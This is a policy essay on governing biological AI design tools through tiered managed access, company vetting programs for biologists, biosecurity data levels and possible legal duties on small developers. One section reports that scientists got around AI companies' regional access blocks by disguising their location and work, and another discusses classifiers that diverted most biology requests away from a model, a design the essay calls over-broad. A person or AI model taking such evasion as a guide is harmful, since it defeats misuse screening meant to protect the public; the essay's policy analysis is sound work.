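Developers can decide who may use a model for as long as they control access to it. Large AI companies already let approved biologists use their models more fully than the public can. Makers of design tools could do the same, but it takes money and staff that a university laboratory rarely has. Access to data can also depend on who is asking, and data may be better to control than models because anyone can rent a computer, but producing new measurements of dangerous pathogens takes a laboratory, money and skill.

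Managed access means giving different users different access to a model or dataset according to who they are and what they need. Biologists are used to it. People who want human genome data usually have to meet strict conditions, and GISAID, a database of pathogen genomes, requires an institutional email address. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that companies also manage access for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, through an interface the company runs, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

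### Matching the access to the tool

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the charity NTI after studying six cases of managed access, interviewing 15 experts and holding a workshop. The framework is advice with no legal force.

A developer first judges the tool's risk by considering how far it could help with any of the framework's potential misuse scenarios. The framework gives these scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from the index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The risk level can rise if the tool's training set includes new experimental data, if it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or if it is useful across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they accept that many developers can't get one.

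In their examples, a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1, the lowest. A model trained on proteins or genomes from across all life, but never tested in a laboratory, is at level 2. One that designs variants of a single virus used in gene therapy is at level 3, and one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments is at level 4. A compute threshold would nearly reverse this order, because the broad model at level 2 would probably need the most computation.

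The developer then chooses whether to give users the full model or let them send requests through an API to a copy that the developer runs.

| Risk level | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
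| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

Above level 1, an API lets the developer relax the conditions by one step. The developer can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests, refuse some requests, and maintain safeguards that someone with the full model could remove. Some APIs let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

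Most design tools are cheap to retrain from published code and data, so the developer of a level 4 tool may have to withhold the data as well as the weights.

User checks also become stricter with each level. At level 2, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Level 3 adds a video call or identity document, and evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. At level 4, the developer examines the project itself, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from DNA suppliers, whose checks on high-risk orders go further because they ship physical material.

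### What this costs an academic group

The orchard group's model, which designs viruses that infect bacteria, would probably be at level 1 or 2 while it is trained only on public genomes. Once the group has tested two hundred designs and retrained the model on the results, the model has at least one of the features that raise the risk, and perhaps two. A cautious professor might then move it to level 3, even though these viruses don't infect people.

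If 300 people a year ask for the full model, level 2 checks at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, and level 3 checks at an hour each would take 300 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. An API would need lighter checks but also a computer that is always on. Renting one H100 chip at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, far more than training a design tool of ordinary size, although a small model could run on cheaper hardware.

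The group would also need a licence that forbids users from passing the model on. No standard licence for such tools exists, and the smaller organisations that Carter and Butchello studied mentioned legal fees as well as hosting fees. Universities with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even simple checks going. American national laboratories, by contrast, were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed.

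Professors also have a reason to choose a low level. Most journals and many funders expect authors to share data and tools openly, and several people in the case studies had negotiated with publishers over what to withhold. A group that rates its tool at level 1 avoids both the negotiation and the expense, and under a voluntary framework nobody has to check the rating.

Shared platforms would remove much of the burden. A funder or research organisation could host many tools, verify each user once and supply standard licences. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform for its own tools. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. That looks like their most useful recommendation, because it would make managing access cheaper for small groups. Someone would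 still have to pay for the computers and staff indefinitely, but research grants usually end after a few years.

### How AI companies vet biologists

A company that runs a general-purpose model can offer different users the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations.

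When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests) sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that had reduced these diversions by about 85% in tests. People could again get help with laboratory results or symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

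The company chose such a broad block because honest and harmful requests can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, after isolating toxic components of snake venom, so a question about venom could come from a drug designer or a poisoner. Knowing who the user is gives the company more evidence when a question is ambiguous.

Life scientists can now apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet that allow more biology work. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. On one protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. At least on that task, a vetted scientist seems to gain more from the looser safeguards than from the stronger model.

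Anthropic also has a plan for research groups that lets the head of a laboratory add its other members. *Expanding support for scientists* limits eligibility to principal investigators, or people in equivalent posts, at academic or non-profit research institutions. The plan did not itself unlock professional biology on Fable, for which the company was setting up a separate programme with the US government.

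OpenAI offers several routes to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's main models for biology, and asks them to describe their organisation and what they want to do. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable life-science model, has stricter conditions, and buying a subscription is not enough to get access. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists two groups that can request it: organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements, and academic laboratories at American universities.

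A further scheme gives select institutions with service agreements a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. OpenAI first considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another OpenAI programme, for government partners and vetted developers building defences against biological threats.

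These rules suit a drug company or an American professor. A university in Ghana would apparently need an Enterprise or Business agreement to request GPT-Rosalind, because the academic route is open only to American laboratories. The retired botanist who had trouble buying DNA would have even more trouble getting access, since OpenAI's routes are for organisations and laboratories. Anthropic invites "life sciences researchers" to apply but describes Mythos as available to vetted organisations, so it is unclear whether a self-employed biologist could get access.

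### When scientists evade the controls

According to KEYT, an American broadcaster, the working scientists in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) evaded controls that included blocks on users from specific regions. Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. A scientist in a blocked region cannot gain access by proving that the work is legitimate. Some will give up or use an open model, but others will disguise their location and their work, which makes it harder for the company to spot someone who is hiding a real plan to cause harm. Giving legitimate users a way to apply for access is therefore good for security as well as fairness. It would not have solved every one of these cases, since nobody outside the company knows whether the scientists would have applied or whether the company should have approved them.

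The same cases show why it is risky to trust people because of where they work. A working scientist can usually supply an institutional email address and a list of publications, which would satisfy much of the level 3 check. Only a project review would be likely to reveal a worrying experiment, and it would depend on truthful documents and frank colleagues.

### Leaving data out

Developers can also limit what a model learns. The Evo 2 team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, although no law required it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the model then performed poorly on some tasks involving viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein model, also did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers excluded viral proteins.

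Leaving sensitive data out of a model's training makes the model less helpful to vaccine researchers. Each team decides for itself which data are too sensitive, and its decision does not bind other teams. If the omitted data are public, users can undo much of the protection by fine-tuning the model on them.

Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to control the most sensitive data before developers can get it. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, while biological data is still relatively costly and requires expertise to produce. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early precautions for genetic engineering.

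The case for controlling access to data is strongest for the small developers that regulators struggle to find. The data that would make a model dangerous have to come from experiments, and the laboratories that can do those experiments are fewer and easier to find than the developers. Many of them already have a review committee.

### Five levels for pathogen data

The proposal sorts data into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could be expected to learn from them. The name is modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

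| Level | Data, in general terms | Condition for access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General sequence and structure data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data linking certain animal viruses to traits such as the hosts they infect | Accredited identity | Hardware keys and watermarks |
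| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses that infect people to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environments |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with traits more dangerous than in known natural forms | Screening in advance | Facial recognition and a full record of where data came from |

In a secure research environment, approved scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already does this for health records. The method is less certain to work for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the environment would also have to prevent anyone from removing the weights.

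Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. A principal investigator would classify a project before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the right to appeal important because applicants for human genetic data have waited months for decisions that some found arbitrary.

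Unlike the July 2026 research policy, the rules would bind every scientist, whoever paid for the work. To keep this affordable for small laboratories, Congress would help fund a shared secure environment, and user fees would support its running costs. If Congress did not act quickly, the National Institutes of Health could begin with its own rules, though these would leave out much of the private sector.

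The proposal covers only newly created data, which makes BDL-1 the least convincing of the restricted levels. One more viral genome adds little to the large collections that are already public. Data from experiments that link genetic changes to a virus's behaviour are scarcer, so restricting them could make more difference.

Even that depends on the assumption that a model needs data on how viruses behave to become good at predicting it. Bloomfield and colleagues make this assumption but say researchers still need to test it. Some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if larger models can do this reliably, the upper levels will protect less than the table suggests.

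The definitions also need to be more specific. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the older DURC policies for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", then use the same phrase to define each restricted level. They recognise that the board would have to replace that phrase with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until the board did so, two committees could easily assign the same dataset to different levels.

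### Who loses access, and is it worth it?

Some biologists think companies have already restricted too much. In Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio*, a June 2026 guest post, an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual use and that Anthropic has to show why biology deserves special restrictions. The complaint was fair about the original block on Fable 5, which caught many harmless questions. But conclusive proof of harm might be an outbreak, so a company can reasonably restrict a narrow set of requests on weaker evidence if legitimate scientists can get approval quickly.

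That approval tends to depend on affiliation. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and some of the people they consulted wanted a human to review applications and legitimate users to pay little or nothing. Someone without a well-known employer could cite membership of a relevant group or explain their work. This would help the botanist, but reviewers could also use their discretion to refuse unusual applicants. Published criteria would limit that discretion, and the appeals and shared credential suggested for DNA orders would also help.

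An API can also give access to people who can't easily use open weights, such as a biologist at a rural hospital who has no suitable computer and no colleague who can program. The biologist could run the model through a simple web page instead, and NTI's framework would let anyone do this for tools at levels 1 and 2.

The drawback is that users depend on the host. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models cut off users everywhere, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Some scientists may also not want to identify themselves. One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of the subjects they study. A platform run by several countries or by an international research body might ease both worries, but it would be harder to set up.

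Restricting access does harm open science, but the harm can be kept small. Other researchers need code, data and weights to check a result or build on it, and Carter and Butchello would treat these as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. Microsoft has tried something similar with the study of DNA-screening software described earlier. *Science* published the paper, while Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation set up tiered access to the sensitive data and tools. A scientist who wants to repeat such work has to apply and wait, which is reasonable for a few hazardous datasets but would be bad if it applied to all of biology.

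Managed access also does not restrict the many design tools that are already open. As with any check before release, restricting a new tool is worthwhile only if it adds a serious danger and is hard to copy, so developers can leave most tools open. Controlling scarce data could allow even more openness, because developers could publish a model trained without those data and worry less that someone would restore the missing ability.

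## What duties could be placed on small developers?

Governments could require small developers to answer a few questions about a model before releasing it, and to have the model tested if the answers are worrying. For most projects this would take an hour or two. The other options, which include committee review, licences, lawsuits and free advice, tend to miss people outside institutions or burden people who pose no danger. China and Denmark have biosecurity laws that apply regardless of who funds the work, and the EU is drafting one. None of the three clearly requires the developer of a design tool to do anything before publishing it.

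The table compares the options for an academic group of one professor and four students. The costs are rough guesses, with members' time valued at $100 an hour.

| Option | Who must comply | Who checks | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee review of in silico projects | Institutions with federal life-science funds, unless a new law adds others | The institution's own committee | $400 for a clear case, $4,000 for a full review |
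| Conditions at release | Grant holders, authors and people who upload models | Funders, journals and model repositories | $200 to $800, plus hosting for any restricted model |
| Duties based on capability | Anyone whose tool might exceed a set limit | A government testing body | $200 for the questions, and perhaps $50,000 for a test unless the government pays |
| Registration or licensing | Every developer, or developers of listed tools | A licensing office | $100 to register, $6,000 or more for a licence |
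| Liability and insurance | Anyone a victim can sue | Insurers beforehand, courts afterwards | Anywhere from $50 to $10,000 a year |
| Free help | Nobody | Nobody, unless the developer asks | $300 |

### Committees, and people who have none

Committee review would be the easiest duty to extend, because funded universities could add the 2024 policy's question about dangerous designs to the evaluations they already do. Most groups would spend half a day on this. A group that answered yes might spend a week on paperwork and wait a month or two for a decision.

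A committee can review a project before anyone trains the model. But nobody knows at that stage exactly what the model will be able to do, so the committee would have to review it again before release. Independent researchers and privately funded companies would still have no committee to review their work.

China has addressed that last problem in two ways. Its 2023 rules on ethics review in science cover sensitive work in the life sciences and AI, and they require a person who belongs to no institution to commission a review from an outside committee. The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, is stricter and applies regardless of the source of funding. It sorts biotechnology research into low, medium and high risk according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, farming or the environment. Only an organisation legally established in China may carry out medium-risk or high-risk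 work, and it must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. Individuals may not buy or keep equipment and biological agents on a control list.

This law is less clear about software. Its definition of biotechnology research includes using science and engineering to understand organisms, which could cover training a genome model. But ministries draw up the standards and lists that determine the risk tier, and a model with no laboratory attached would rank above low risk only if they decided it should.

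China grades AI separately. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, nonbinding guidance from September 2025, suggests grading systems by where people use them, how capable they are and how widely they have spread. A design tool with 300 users would presumably rank low on the third criterion, however hazardous it was, even though the framework lists the spread of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons as a danger. The compulsory security assessment for public generative AI services depends on whether a service could sway public opinion, which a protein model can hardly do. A Chinese design tool may therefore be covered by neither the biotechnology rules nor the AI rules, much like an American one.

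Barring individuals from risky work would be a bad rule to copy for software, because it would stop careful consultants who work alone but not people who ignore the rule on a home computer. It would be better to let independent researchers commission a review of their work, which a few universities could offer for a modest fee.

### Conditions at the point of release

Funders, journals and model repositories could require a safety declaration before they fund, publish or host a developer's work. The developer would describe the training data, answer a page of questions and say who can access the model's weights. A repository that received a worrying answer could host the model with restricted access instead of refusing it.

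Repositories matter most here, because independent researchers and people who fine-tune other people's models use them too. Repository staff could not examine every upload, but they could check a sample and follow up on complaints.

Funders, journals and repositories differ greatly in their influence over small developers. A funder can withhold the last payment of a grant. A journal can refuse a paper, but often too late to matter. A repository can take a model down, but the developer can put it on another website the same day. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want biosecurity compliance to become a condition of federal research funding, which would make funders' conditions much harder to ignore, though only for people with grants.

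Congress could also put the duty on repositories, which are few and easy to find. The case for this resembles the case for regulating DNA suppliers, but repositories are easier to bypass. A developer they all refuse can post the tool on a web page, while a customer refused by every DNA supplier has to find another way to make the material. Conditions at release would therefore mostly catch carelessness. That is still worth doing, since most people who publish a hazardous tool presumably do not realise it is hazardous.

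### Duties that depend on what a tool can do

A rule based on capability would apply to both a student and Google DeepMind. A government body would publish a general list of worrying capabilities, and every developer of a biological or chemical model would answer questions based on it. A model would be tested only if the developer's answers were worrying, and its release would be restricted only if the test result was above a set limit.

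Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, should set the standards for these assessments. They also want developers of high-risk systems to watch for misuse after release and report incidents. Such monitoring is possible for a company that runs its own model, but not for a professor who has published the weights. Congress would have to exempt open models from the monitoring duty or accept that the duty would in effect ban open release of high-risk tools.

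The test is difficult to do safely. Halstead quotes a warning from tool developers that evaluations "should be undertaken with precaution to avoid creating roadmaps for misuse". A safer method is to withhold some published laboratory results from the model, ask it to predict them, and check how close it comes. This produces no new information about pathogens, but it measures skill only on organisms that scientists have already studied.

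Tests can also be wrong. Suppose 100 models reach testing and 20 of them are hazardous. A test that catches nine in ten hazardous models and wrongly flags one in ten of the others would flag 26 models, eight of them harmless, and miss two hazardous ones. A failed test should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an immediate ban.

### The EU's draft law

The EU is considering part of such a system. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act*, a draft regulation dated 16 December 2025, is mostly about financing and speeding up health biotechnology, but one part deals with misuse. It would set up an Advisory Group on Biosecurity of up to 25 independent experts, who would track what AI models can do in biology and look for "biological systemic risk". The recitals link this risk to models that could help someone develop new and more dangerous biological threats. They mention both specialised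 tools and broader models trained on biological sequences, and set no minimum for computation or revenue.

If the experts have reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act poses such a risk, they must send a "qualified alert" to the Commission and the member states. Half of the experts can issue an alert, which must include the facts behind the suspicion and a contact at the developer. The Commission and national governments must then take "appropriate measures" to control the risk. For a model covered by the AI Act, the experts would instead inform a scientific panel set up under that Act, which could alert the EU's AI Office.

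Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find the AI Act's wording ambiguous for large biological models such as ESM3. They think it would be desirable for providers of such models to have the Act's systemic-risk duties, which include assessing and reducing dual-use risks. But applying those duties would help only with the few biological models that are both very large and fairly general.

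The articles on the advisory group place no direct duty on developers. A team of five in Utrecht would not have to test its model, register it or wait before publishing it. The team might first hear of the law when an official emailed about an alert, weeks after it had posted the weights. By then, few measures would still work. The advisory group's experts would have no express power to demand a model or its data, so they would depend on published papers and on developers who chose to cooperate. The draft tells the Commission to propose ways of reducing these risks, including regulation, so duties could come later. The draft's duty to act on an alert mistakenly refers to a paragraph about encouraging dialogue instead of the paragraph on alerts, and legislators should correct this.

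The European Commission's proposed rules on materials, by contrast, would cover any person or firm that supplies a listed "biotechnology product of concern", such as certain DNA sequences. Suppliers would have to check the customer's identity and affiliation, judge whether the need is legitimate, and keep records for three years. Sellers would have 24 hours to report a suspicious transaction. National governments could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. The customer checks would also apply to universities and researchers, except when they supply someone employed by the same organisation. The group in Utrecht would therefore have to vet a colleague in Lyon before sending her a listed sequence, but it could put its model online without vetting anyone.

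The draft would make it hard for people who work alone to buy listed products. According to the recitals, suppliers should not provide these products to the general public, and delivery to a home address is one of the warning signs.

None of this is law yet. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held their first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) scheduled working-level talks in July on the clinical trials chapter. The European Parliament Intergroup on Cancer and Rare Diseases' *Expert Dialogue on the EU Biotech Act*, a notice for an event on 12 October, still describes the regulation as a proposal. A companion directive on genetically modified microbes has moved faster. *GM microbes* (2026), by the campaign group Save Our Seeds, puts the first negotiation between Parliament and the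 governments on 7 December. That meeting will not settle the biosecurity articles, which are in the regulation.

### Registration and licensing

Under a registration rule, developers would only have to tell the government that a model exists. Registering would take an hour and would give officials a list of people to contact if a problem came to light, though most of those people would already be named on a published paper.

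A licence is a much heavier duty, because the developer has to wait for permission. Denmark has a licensing system for materials. Under a 2008 law, anyone who wants to hold, make or use certain dangerous biological agents needs a licence from a national biosecurity centre. This applies to private companies and universities, and would also apply to a hobbyist. The licence holder has to name a person responsible for biosecurity, assess the site's vulnerabilities and keep an inventory, and inspectors visit.

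The Danish law is poorly suited to software. The law also covers "related materials", a term that United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 uses for equipment and technology that could help someone design or make a weapon. That might include a program written for such a purpose, but it does not obviously include an ordinary protein model that a student posts online for free. Most of the licence conditions make sense for materials kept in a freezer but not for a file that anyone can copy. Other countries could still adopt the law's scope, which depends on what a person has and not on who employs them.

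Halstead thinks governments may eventually need to approve especially high-risk tools before publication. Licensing every design tool would be unreasonable, because the licensing office would spend nearly all its time on harmless models and a doctoral student could lose a year waiting. In the United States, it would also face the free-speech objections to any system that delays publication. Licensing is easier to defend if it covers only the few tools that fail a capability test, but the two options are then almost the same.

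### Liability, insurance and safe harbours

Making developers pay for harm would require no new office or forms. When defendants could not afford the damages, the usual solution is to require insurance, as for drivers.

Insurance for small developers would be hard to price. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to $1 billion of harm, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the chance is one in ten million, it is $100. Insurers have no record of claims to help them choose between those figures. They would probably limit the cover, say to $5 million. Even at the higher chance, the expected payout would then be only $50 a year, so the premium could be low, but the policy would cover only 0.5% of the damage. With so little at stake, an insurer would also have no reason to pay for a safety test, and the main benefit supporters hope for is that insurers will check models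 carefully.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would reward careful organisations as well as threatening careless ones. Organisations with independent audits, thorough adversarial testing and safeguards that screen sequences could receive tax credits, preference in government purchasing, priority access to federal testing facilities, and a safe harbour (some legal protection if a victim sues). These incentives are more useful to companies than to other small developers. A university usually pays no income tax, and a hobbyist sells nothing to the government. A safe harbour does little for a student who has no money to lose in a lawsuit. It could matter to a university, though, because its lawyers may otherwise advise a professor not to test at all, since a bad result would be evidence in court.

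### Free help

The testing facility is the most valuable item on that list for an academic group. A shared facility could run the same test on many models, with staff who know how to handle a dangerous result. The group would send its model and a short description, and get back a score and some advice.

RAND's planned calculator would come before that. A developer could use it in an afternoon, before deciding whether to publish. But developers would enter their own answers, and nobody would have to act on the result. A developer who suspects a problem and wants to publish anyway could skip it. A public calculator would also have to be vague about what makes a tool dangerous, so that it didn't help people find dangerous tools.

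Free help is the only one of these options that could both start without new legal powers and reach developers in any country. It would also make the binding options fairer, because a government that provides the test can reasonably require developers to use it.

### One release under two rules

Suppose the orchard group, a professor and four students, wants to publish a new version of its model, retrained on the results from its two hundred phages. The new version fails a capability test. It was built for viruses that infect bacteria, but on published data it also predicts a sensitive trait in other viruses more accurately than the limit allows, which nobody had expected.

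Under conditions at release, the group reports the result to its funder and to the repository. The repository requires people to apply for the weights, and the funder accepts this. The process delays the paper by two weeks and takes perhaps twenty hours of work, worth $2,000. If the professor thinks the test is wrong, she can put the weights on the laboratory's own website, but she would annoy the funder and might lose the next grant. If the money came from a foundation with no such conditions, she would risk only her account with the repository.

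Under a law based on capability, the testing body has 30 days to examine the case, and the group may not publish the weights until it has done so. The group's scientists repeat the test and find that one public dataset accounts for most of the unexpected skill. The group could restrict access or appeal, but it chooses to remove those data and train the model again, which takes three weeks of a student's time and a few hundred dollars of computing. The new version is slightly worse at predicting which phages will protect pears, but it passes, and the group publishes it openly about two months late. The delay and paperwork cost around $15,000 in total. The law would have applied in the same way regardless of who paid for the research or which website the group used.

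A cooperative professor would release the tool safely under either rule, with less burden under the first. The law matters when the professor disagrees. It could also affect a developer who never ran the test, but only if it penalizes skipping the questions. If duties began only when a developer knew of a bad result, developers could most easily avoid them by not testing.

### Should any of these duties be binding?

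The first argument for leaving small developers alone is that the evidence of risk is thin. Halstead thinks most biological tools pose limited risks, and notes that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI. RAND based its ratings on reading about the tools, not testing them. If a government imposed heavy duties on this evidence, it might delay many medicines to prevent very few attacks, or none.

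Developers could also leave to avoid new duties. The European Commission reports that 66 of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that went public over six years chose a stock exchange outside the EU, but it attributes this to scattered and shallow European capital markets. American biopharma start-ups received about nine times as much late-stage funding as EU ones. A company that goes abroad for funding will not necessarily move to avoid a questionnaire, and an academic group is even less likely to. Differing national rules on screening also cost firms money, and the Commission argues that a single binding rule would be cheaper for companies that already have good security.

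One argument for binding duties is that there are many developers. Halstead doubts that so many research groups would all follow voluntary rules, and expects governments to need legal requirements if they decide that safeguards are necessary. If twenty groups each had a hazardous tool and were each 95% likely to follow a voluntary rule, the chance that all twenty would follow it would be about 36%, and one open release would put that group's tool into circulation. If a legal penalty raised each group's likelihood of compliance to 99%, the chance that all twenty would comply would be about 82%.

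That is a good reason for a binding rule, but only for hazardous tools. The weak evidence is a good reason to require very little of developers at first. If the developers of all 1,196 recent models in Epoch AI's count had spent two hours answering questions, the total cost would have been about $240,000. Testing 100 of the models at $50,000 each would have cost $5 million, which a government could pay. Only the models that failed the tests would face a delay or restricted access.

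For the first year or two, a government that is still unsure could require developers to answer the questions but let them choose whether to act on the answers. It would learn how many developers answer yes, how often the tests are wrong and whether any developers move abroad, and it could use that information to set the thresholds for restricting release.
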